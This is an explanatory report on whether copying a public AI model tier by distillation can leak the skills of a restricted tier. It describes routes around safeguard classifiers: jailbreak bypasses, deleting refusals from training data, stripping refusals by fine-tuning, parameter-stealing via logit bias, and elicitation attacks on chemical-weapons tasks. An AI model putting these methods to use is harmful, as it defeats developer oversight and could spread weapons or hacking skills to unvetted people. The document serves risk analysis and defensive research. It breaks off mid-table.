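# Can restricted AI capabilities leak through distillation of public model tiers?

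## What is a restricted tier, and how could a copy acquire its skills?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI developers use it on their own products to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one. A company that cannot build a leading model can also buy access to someone else's, collect its answers to many questions, and train a student on them.

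In 2026 two of the leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, released some of their strongest models in tiers. Anyone may use the public tier, which has safeguards on. The restricted tier is the same model or a stronger one, with some safeguards off, and is open only to vetted users. Developers split access this way because some skills are useful for both defense and attack. For example, a model that finds flaws in a web browser helps both the people who repair browsers and the people who break into them. Distillation threatens this arrangement because a student model trained on the public tier's outputs belongs to whoever trained it. If the student learns the dangerous skills but not the safeguards, its owner has something like the restricted tier without having been vetted.

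### What the student learns from

A language model is a network with billions of numerical parameters, called weights. It writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary and sampling one. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, and it costs a small fraction of the original training. Someone copying a model's skills therefore has little reason to train a new model from scratch. An open-weight model is a convenient student (the model that learns the skills) because anyone can download its weights, retrain it, or remove its refusals.

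In the fullest form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at every step. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the teacher's answer, $y_t$ for its token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that. Let $p_T$ stand for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for those of a student with weights $\theta$. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

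where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's and is zero only when the two agree. To compute it the copier needs the teacher's probability for every token at every step and, in this standard form, a student with the same vocabulary. A developer that distils its own model has both. A paying customer usually gets the finished text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. What remains is ordinary next-token training, in which the student learns to give high probability to whatever the teacher happened to write:

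$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the second objective equals the first plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution. That entropy does not depend on $\theta$, so the same student minimises both. The objectives differ in how much each answer reveals. Suppose the teacher, partway through a sentence about a bug, gives 60% to one diagnosis, 30% to a second and 10% to everything else. The full distribution shows these probabilities directly, but a sampled answer shows only one word, so the copier would need about two hundred samples at that same point to estimate the 30% with a standard error of three percentage points. In practice, a copier spreads the queries over many prompts and relies on the student to generalise.

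Both formulas average over the prompts the copier chose to send, so neither has a term for prompts it didn't send or answers it didn't receive. The student's behaviour in those cases depends on how it generalises, which largely determines whether restricted capabilities leak.

### Two ways to build the tiers

A developer can sell the same model with and without safeguards. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable has safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that detect potential misuse. When they flag a request as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The developer can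 also remove safeguards by subject. Glasswing partners got the model without the cyber safeguards, while a planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

Anthropic's apps switch to Opus automatically. A copier would more likely work through the programming interface. There, according to Anthropic (2026), the system by default blocks the request and returns a reason with a category, and a customer who wants Opus to answer has to set that up.

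The two tiers differ greatly in what they can do on requests that trigger the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, includes a test in which a model starts from known crashes in the Firefox browser and tries to build a working exploit, in a test harness without some of the browser's usual defences. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A second test, ExploitBench, covers 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards up to 16 flags for progress from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 flags and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 of these attempts, so Anthropic concluded that Fable gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion applies only to what users can get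 through the interface, and Fable still has the same weights as Mythos 5.

Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, after the US government placed export controls on them. It began restoring access at the end of the month, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic has kept the same design in later versions. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, dated 1 September, describes two configurations of one model, as does its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November. By then, organisations could apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

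The alternative is to give the public a separately trained, less able network and keep the stronger one behind the vetting. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026, when it began offering Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class, only to Glasswing partners, while the general public had access to its Opus models. Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 70.8% of the Firefox trials, 62 points more than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 customers could not have closed that gap by defeating a filter, because the model itself lacked the skill.

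OpenAI's arrangement seems to lie between the two. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* compared Anthropic's plan with OpenAI's practice of giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that by August OpenAI had divided its access programme, Daybreak, into a Blue and a Red tier and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved users. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes special training in finding and confirming flaws that an attacker could exploit, and in keeping to the limits set by the researchers in charge. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved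 customers could use it at first. The model is also related to a public one. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls it an Astra model, after OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra. If the restricted model is the public one plus extra cyber training, then someone copying the public tier can acquire the general ability the two models share but is not exposed to what the extra training added.

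### Why the safeguards stay behind

In Anthropic's design, the teacher available to a copier depends on the request. In the formulas above, $p_T$ is Fable when the classifiers pass a request. When they flag one, the copier gets either Opus 4.8 or no answer. A student trained on all the responses therefore learns from Fable in most subjects and, at best, from Opus 4.8 in the flagged ones.

Distillation does not copy the classifiers. Anthropic explains in the system card that its cyber safeguard works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers passing through Claude's network, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, whose verdict is combined with the probe's to decide whether to block. Neither component is in the text that customers receive, and the training objective does not reward the student for reproducing them. A copier also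 couldn't attach the probe to another model, because a probe fits the internals of one particular network. When Anthropic set up a public contest for attacking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, it reused the classifier and the probe's training data but had to train a new probe on Opus.

Refusals are a partial exception. Developers also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and a student trained on those refusals will learn some reluctance. But the copier controls the training set and can delete the refusals. The notices and reason codes that accompany Fable's blocks make it easy to see which prompts the classifiers caught. The copier also owns the student's weights, so a little fine-tuning can remove any reluctance that remains.

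### Four routes for a leak

A copy could acquire restricted skills most directly from answers that the filter should have stopped. Fable's filter is strong but imperfect. In an external contest before launch, over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported to Anthropic that its testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about offensive hacking and about two more days to get several malicious steps in a row, though they could not reliably extract a complete long task. The incident behind the export controls came days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code that demonstrated an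 exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

These tests all measured whether an attacker could complete a task. A copier needs training data, and one leaked exploit provides little of it, so the bypass has to keep working across many requests. The developer now retains all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for such patterns. But a copier does not need finished attacks. In the ExploitBench runs, the classifiers flagged an attempt after 27 turns on average, out of a budget of 300. Unless the filter fires earlier in live use, a blocked attempt may still yield a couple of dozen turns of the stronger model reading code and planning.

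A copy could also acquire a dangerous skill from harmless answers that teach something related. For example, explaining why a program corrupts its own memory is everyday debugging, but it is also the groundwork for an exploit. In an elicitation attack, someone trains an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless answers to improve it at a harmful task. Researchers have already tried this in chemistry. A filter can counter it only by blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic does this deliberately and calls the extra blocking a "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. A larger margin inconveniences ordinary users, and the classifier that fixed the Amazon bypass added to the problem by flagging more routine coding and debugging. A developer that sells a coding model cannot block much of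 that work.

A copier might also never ask about the dangerous subject. It could collect answers about mathematics, software and planning, train a generally able student model on them, and then adapt that student for harm with public exploit write-ups and some fine-tuning of its own. The subject filters would have nothing to catch. Anthropic reported early data in which more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and wrote that in those sessions Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos. That figure describes ordinary customers, and a copier could choose prompts that trigger fallback less often. Some evidence suggests that dangerous skills come mostly from general ability. The Hacker News, a security news site, relays Anthropic's account that Mythos Preview was not explicitly trained to hack, and that its hacking skills emerged from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy.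 Mythos-class models also outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for that task. The student may not gain such skills in the same way, though, because a copy may pick up the manner of the answers and much less of the ability behind them.

The developer's remaining filter against this route screens for distillation itself, which is why distillation is one of Fable's flagged categories, along with weapons and hacking. Anthropic says it worries that others could release near-frontier abilities without appropriate safeguards. Copiers have allegedly trained on Fable 5 despite the filter.

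The last route is through traces of a teacher's other traits, which its outputs may carry even when their content has nothing to do with those traits. A student may absorb these traces along with the content, and a filter that checks only meaning would not detect them. For tiered release, the worry would be that Fable's answers about cooking carry faint traces of a skill that its classifiers always block. This route is the most speculative of the four for skills, because a disposition such as a preference is much simpler to pass on than the ability to write an exploit.

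How much each route matters depends on the design of the tiers. If the tiers share weights, every answer that gets past the classifiers comes from the network that has the dangerous skill, and all four routes are open in principle. If the public model is a weaker one trained separately, even a perfect jailbreak and a perfect copy would give an attacker only the weaker model's abilities. But the developer then withholds the stronger model's general capabilities along with its dangerous skills. Anthropic said it accepted so many false alarms on Fable 5 because it wanted to make those general capabilities widely available.

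## How much of a model's ability can be learned from its answers?

A customer who can only send prompts and read answers might try to copy a model's parameters, its style, or its ability to do difficult work. If the tiers share the same parameters, copying all of them would defeat tiered release, but outsiders have so far recovered only a small part of a large commercial model this way. Style is easy to copy, and in 2023 many people who had copied it mistakenly thought they had copied ability too. Strong evidence that ability can be copied came later, when developers began training student models on worked reasoning.

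### Recovering the parameters

The last step of a language model is simple. The earlier layers turn a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, written $g_\theta(p)$. The last layer multiplies that list by a matrix $W$, which gives each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary a score, called a logit:

$$z = W\,g_\theta(p)$$

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the list. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is 4,096, so the 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent directions.

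Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to recover the last layer of OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They sent more than $h$ random prompts, where $h$ is the model's width, and stacked the resulting score vectors into a matrix. The number of independent directions in that matrix equals $h$. The same calculation yields $W G$, where $W$ is the last layer and $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix, so the attacker recovers the last layer up to a change of coordinates.

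OpenAI's interface did not return every score. It gave log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to tokens of their choice. The researchers added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed those tokens into the top five next to a reference token $R$. If $y$ stands for the log-probabilities that come back, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

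because the normalising term is the same for both tokens and cancels. Repeating this across the vocabulary rebuilds the full list of scores, apart from a constant that does not affect the probabilities.

The attack was cheap. Recovering the whole matrix cost $4 for OpenAI's small model ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the width, which cost $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

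The matrix cannot do anything useful on its own, though, because it only translates a finished internal result into words. The work of analysing a program, for example, happens in the layers that compute $g_\theta(p)$. In LLaMA 7B the matrix holds about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more than this one layer, because the layers beneath it are nonlinear, and they saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces anyway, and many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) still describes the last layer as the easy target, and describes copying a multi-billion-parameter model from queries as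 unlikely.

### Style without ability

People who want to copy a model train their own on its answers. By the spring of 2023, several groups had fine-tuned open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. One group estimated that its model, Vicuna, had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether students like these had really caught up. The researchers trained three base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA) on two kinds of data. The broad set held about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. The narrow set held about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the Natural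 Questions test.

Around 70 crowd workers then compared ChatGPT's answers to 255 prompts with those of students trained on the broad set, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B's score fell from 20% to 15% after training on the broad set, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on general knowledge and coding tests also stayed flat or fell. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more conversations didn't.

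The raters were responding to the style of the answers. Before training, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training on the largest amount of data it did so in 81%. A second sample from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time, so LLaMA had almost nothing left to learn about when to use a list. The share of LLaMA's answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, it explained a machine-learning algorithm using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors. Using GPT-4 as a judge produced much the same preferences.

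The researchers argued that a model acquires most of its knowledge in its original training, on perhaps a thousand times more text than the imitation set contained, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. The results from the narrow set fit this explanation. Training on it raised LLaMA 13B from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Six thousand examples cannot have supplied most of the facts in the test, so the student probably learned to give short, direct answers from what it already knew.

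These results were reassuring for developers in 2023, but less so for anyone trying to keep a particular dangerous skill from being copied, since a copier can concentrate on that skill. The student models in the study were also weak by later standards, and their training data was mostly ordinary chat.

### Training on worked reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before its final answer. DeepSeek trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for getting them right. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes six distilled students. These are open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1, going through the data two or three times. The students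 had no reinforcement learning of their own.

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME is a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
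|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

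DeepSeek did not list the students' scores before training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports them for the two smallest students, using one protocol for all models. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model rose from 11.3% to 28.7% and the 7B model from 20.7% to 52.3%. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model rose from 51.7% to 84.9% and the 7B model from 64.3% to 94.1%. Unlike the crowd workers' ratings, these gains cannot come from a confident tone, because the tests check whether the final answer is right.

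The 2023 study may still be right. The two smallest students came from Qwen2.5-Math, a line of models specialised in mathematics, so they started with a good deal of relevant knowledge. The tests also cover the subjects where R1 reasons best, so the result is closer to narrow imitation on a very large scale than to copying all of a model's abilities. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and had its complete reasoning traces, whereas customers of OpenAI and Anthropic often see only summaries, as Libon and colleagues note.

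### How results vary with data, size and teacher

Copying a model may take far fewer than 800,000 examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's answers to 920 past AIME problems and kept the wrong ones, about 15% of the set. The paper still found that distillation could beat reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model.

How much a student learns from a small set of answers depends on the student's size and the difficulty of the task. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models trained on s1K, a curated set of 1,000 problems with long solutions. At 32B, the s1K student came close to DeepSeek's on MATH (87.0% against 91.4%) and matched it on GPQA (60.1% against 59.6%), but scored only 36.7% on AIME, against 83.3%. At 1.5B, the s1K student was far behind even on MATH, with 42.6% against 81.8%. The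 AIME scores appear to be based on 30 questions, so each question changes a score by more than three points, but that cannot explain a gap of 14 questions.

Adding more data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) increased a training set in steps from 16,500 to 88,900 examples. Llama 3.1 8B's average score across five benchmarks rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, while DeepSeekMath 7B, which started out stronger, rose from 77.9% to 80.6%. For both models, each of the last two increases added half a point or less. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports that two of four copying methods even produced less capable students with 10,000 queries than with 100.

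The quality of the questions can matter more than their number. *ScaleDiff* (2025) describes a 7B student trained only by fine-tuning, on a set built around difficult problems. It scored 73.0% on AIME 2024 and 58.7% on AIME 2025, while DeepSeek's 7B student scored 53.0% and 41.7% in the same evaluation. Within eight months of R1's release, a 7B student was doing about as well on AIME 2024 as DeepSeek's 32B student had. Libon and colleagues count a copier's distinct prompts separately from its total calls because writing thousands of new prompts that draw out useful reasoning is harder than calling the model again.

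The most systematic account of student and teacher size comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study by researchers at Apple and Oxford. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula to the student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

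Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's size, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student learns from. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of text, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more data, and the student's loss converges on the teacher's as size and data both grow without limit. The middle factor grows as the teacher improves relative to the student. Past a certain point it grows faster than $L_T$ falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

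The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, but it describes students that start from nothing and see the teacher's full probabilities, unlike a copier's students. The shape of the relationship is therefore more useful here than its constants. The study also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough data or computing power. In this setting, distillation saves time and money but does not produce results that ordinary training could not reach.

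Experiments on reasoning also show the capacity gap. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) paired Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 14B as teachers and students on mathematics problems. A 0.5B student peaked at 40.8% accuracy under a 3B teacher, 39.0% under a 7B teacher and 37.7% under a 14B teacher. Larger students kept gaining from larger teachers until the two were about the same size. The 14B student's accuracy, for instance, rose from 77.7% under the smallest teacher to 87.3% under the largest.

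Their method has the student write its own solutions while the teacher scores every token, so it too needs the teacher's probabilities. But a similar mismatch occurs when the student learns from text alone. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that models of 235 and 671 billion parameters were often worse teachers than the 32B model QwQ, and that pairing R1 with a 3B student often failed. Teachers from a distant model family also tended to give worse results. The paper found no simple rule for choosing a teacher. Someone copying a frontier model would therefore do well to use the largest student available, preferably one whose reasoning already resembles the teacher's.

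Bao and colleagues also found that whenever the student was larger than the teacher, it ended up more accurate. This qualifies a common view, repeated in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that a student can't outperform its teacher. A weak but well-trained teacher can pass on a skill that a stronger student then uses better. In a tiered release, a weaker public model therefore doesn't strictly limit what a copy of it can do. But the extra ability comes from the student, and its owner had it before querying the public model.

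### Does reinforcement learning replace the teacher?

A copier can also train the student by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, either after distillation or instead of it. DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on a Qwen 32B base model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was only fine-tuned on R1's samples. Earlier attempts to apply reinforcement learning to a 7B and a 16B model had not meaningfully improved their AIME scores.

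*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite result. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for Qwen, Llama and Gemma students, even when the researchers kept only the teacher's correct answers. The two findings are probably compatible, because the teachers in the later study were Qwen2.5 models of around 7B to 14B that had been trained with reinforcement learning, and students could learn much less from them than from R1.

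Practice also depends on the student sometimes succeeding, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a 1.5B mathematics model solved 56.7% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts per problem, and a 3B general model solved 43.3%. QwQ-32B solved 76.7% within 64 attempts. A teacher, by contrast, can show a small model solutions to the problems it never solves itself.

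Distillation followed by reinforcement learning seems to work best. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists results for DeepSeek's distilled models after other groups trained them further with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the best 1.5B version rose from 28.9% to 43.1%, the best 7B version from 55.5% to 69.8%, and a 32B version from 72.6% to 79.7%, nearly R1's own score.

Some of these gains shrink on re-testing. In the *ScaleDiff* evaluation, the same 7B pair scored 53.0% and 59.7%, cutting the improvement from 14 points to about 7. Short training runs also add little. In *RLKD* (2025), standard reinforcement learning on 3,200 examples changed the AIME score of DeepSeek's 7B student by less than three points. Still, a copier who has used the teacher to start training a student may be able to continue without it, and blocking the account at that stage would then be too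 late. This applies most to skills that a computer can check, such as writing exploits, and less to those that need a laboratory test, such as designing a chemical synthesis.

### What carries over, and what the student must already know

Distillation readily transfers methods of working. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, after learning to work through problems at length as R1 does. Distillation can also transfer longer sequences of actions. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a small student trained on a stronger model's recorded sessions completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a test of operating websites. This is relevant to hacking, which also involves many steps with tools.

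Knowledge transfers less well than mathematical ability. The 1.5B student that outscored GPT-4o in mathematics scored 33.8% on a graduate-level science test, where GPT-4o scored 49.9% and guessing gets about 25%. The 70B student scored 65.2%. All six students learned from the same 800,000 samples, so the differences between them must come from their capacity to learn and their earlier training.

A student may not learn sound reasoning even when its answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) distilled medical reasoning into several students and used another model to judge each step. In capable students of 8B to 32B parameters, the final answers got better while the steps got worse. Only Mistral 7B, the weakest student, improved on both. This is a milder form of the problem from 2023, since the student again learns the appearance of careful work faster than the substance.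 Flawed reasoning can still lead to the right multiple-choice answer, but an exploit usually fails if one step is wrong.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures whether a student can use a particular correct solution by showing it part of the solution and counting how often it can finish the rest. A correct solution can fail this test because the student lacks a fact or technique that the solution uses without explaining. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites related work in which small students learned better from short solutions than from long ones.

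Someone copying a hacking skill would therefore want a student model that already reads code well and has learned how programs manage memory, so that the teacher's answers mostly train it to apply that knowledge. The students in these experiments had at most 70 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. A larger open-weight model would start with more of the necessary knowledge, so these results probably understate what someone using one could achieve.

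## Can harmless answers teach a dangerous skill?

An elicitation attack trains an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless answers, so it involves nothing that a safeguard classifier should block. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on chemical weapons tasks. The researchers came from Anthropic, the data company Scale AI and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The main model they trained closed about 39% of the gap between itself and an unrestricted Claude model.

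### What the researchers did

The attack combines an open-weight model with a frontier model. The open-weight model will answer anything once someone has removed its safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as much easier than removing those of a closed model. But it typically lacks the chemistry knowledge to write a coherent weapons procedure. The frontier model has more of this knowledge but refuses such requests, and the attacker doesn't try to get around its refusals. Once the open-weight model has been trained on the frontier model's harmless answers, the attacker needs only the open-weight model, which can run on private machines without an account.

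The researchers first prepared requests about making harmless organic (roughly, carbon-based) molecules, because most chemical weapons are also organic. They then collected detailed answers from a frontier model, usually Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Finally, they fine-tuned an open-weight student model on about 5,000 pairs of requests and answers, or 9.7 million tokens. They used four students: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They started with versions of these models that had already been altered so that they would never refuse, so any improvement after training could not be due to fewer refusals.

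Some of the molecules might have been directly useful to a weapons maker, which would have spoiled the test. The researchers had a jailbroken Claude rate each molecule's usefulness for chemical weapons three times on a scale from 1 to 5, and dropped any that averaged above 2. A real attacker would have no reason to do this, but the researchers wanted their results to hold even if developers got better at filtering out directly harmful material.

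The students then attempted eight tasks that Anthropic had earlier used to test its safeguard classifiers. The tasks cover making, purifying, scaling up, weaponising and safely handling toxic agents. Although they are labelled "chemical weapons", one is mostly about laboratory safety, and another concerns a biological agent more than a chemical one.

Two baselines tested whether the frontier model was needed. In the first, the open-weight model wrote both the requests and the answers, then trained on them. In the second, it trained on 14 million tokens of free chemistry textbooks at high-school to undergraduate level.

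### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues report their results as performance gap recovered, or PGR, which is the share of the distance between a weak and a strong model's scores that training closes:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{m(F)-m(W)}{m(S)-m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is the score on a task, $W$ is the weak model before training, $F$ is the same model after fine-tuning, and $S$ is the strong model, which in this study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a jailbreak that made it answer. Suppose the weak model scores 2.0, the fine-tuned model 3.0 and the strong model 4.5. Fine-tuning has then closed 1.0 of the 2.5 points between the weak and strong models, so the PGR is 40%. The PGR is negative if fine-tuning lowers the score and above 100% if the fine-tuned model outscores the strong one.

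When the strong model is barely better than the weak one, even a tiny improvement is a large share of the gap. The average therefore includes only tasks where the strong model led by more than four standard errors, all weighted equally.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap on average, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest student, recovered 24.7%. Students that trained on their own answers improved little or got worse, and Llama 3.3 70B had a PGR of −4.6% after training on textbooks. The textbooks' format doesn't explain this result, because the PGR was still −1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, when the researchers turned the sections into questions and answers to match the data from Claude. They conclude that frontier models may be uniquely useful for this kind of attack. The textbook baseline doesn't fully support this conclusion, since introductory textbooks rarely contain full laboratory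 procedures and other public material might teach more.

The students seem to have gained more skill than factual knowledge. The researchers checked how often Llama's answers contained a correct synthesis route, the sequence of reactions that leads to the product. After fine-tuning, the rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and barely changed on two others. But when the researchers supplied the correct route, the fine-tuned model generally used it as well as the original model did, or better. Most of the tasks with the smallest gains were synthesis tasks. In the mathematics and science experiments described earlier, students also picked up methods more easily than knowledge. This is somewhat reassuring because a weapons maker would need the missing facts, but the rise from 0% to 11% means that harmless data can sometimes bring out a harmful fact.

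### A teacher behind classifiers

In most of these experiments, the teacher was a model with ordinary refusal training. The researchers also tried a demonstration system that guarded Claude with classifiers and had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It blocked 99.92% of their harmless synthesis requests, along with some very basic chemistry questions, so they asked about everyday subjects that involve chemistry, such as soap making. After they discarded refusals, 4,035 question-answer pairs remained. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 49.0% of the gap when trained on these pairs, compared with 47.2% when trained on harmless synthesis answers from an unguarded model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

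This closely resembles distilling a public tier that shares its weights with a restricted one. The classifiers blocked almost all open discussion of how to make chemicals, which would make the system much less useful to chemists, but the student model still learned as much as it did without them.

### Teacher, quantity and subject

Stronger teachers made the attack work better. The researchers sent the same harmless requests to successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B, trained on the answers, improved with each release in both families. With Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, it recovered 71.1% of the gap, and about 180% on one task. The capacity gap that held back small students in mathematics did not appear here, perhaps because a 70-billion-parameter student is large enough to learn from these teachers.

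The 71.1% still uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model in the formula, so it doesn't measure how close the student came to its own teacher. To continue the invented example, suppose a newer teacher lifts the student from 2.0 to 3.8. The student has recovered 72% of the gap to the old strong model's 4.5, but if the newer teacher scores 6.0, it has recovered only 45% of the gap to that teacher. A student can therefore become more dangerous while falling further behind the frontier. For anyone trying to contain a particular skill, the absolute level matters more. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that if a frontier model is far past some dangerous level of ability, an open-weight model trained on its answers could pass that level too.

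This also limits what Anthropic gains by sending Fable 5's chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Someone who trains a model on those fallback answers has a weaker teacher than Fable 5, but a newer one than the Claude 4 Opus that produced the 71.1% result. Nobody has published the same experiment with Opus 4.8.

The amount of data mattered only on some tasks. Some scores stopped improving after 500 examples, while others were still rising at 10,000. According to slides that Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues presented under the same title, a significant gain required about 1,000 examples. This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from an early experiment that did not control for answer length.

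The subject of the training data mattered a good deal. The table gives the average gap recovered by Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the training sets except the textbooks. The standard errors for the five harmless subjects it covered range from 3.4 to 4.9 points.

| Training data | Gap recovered |
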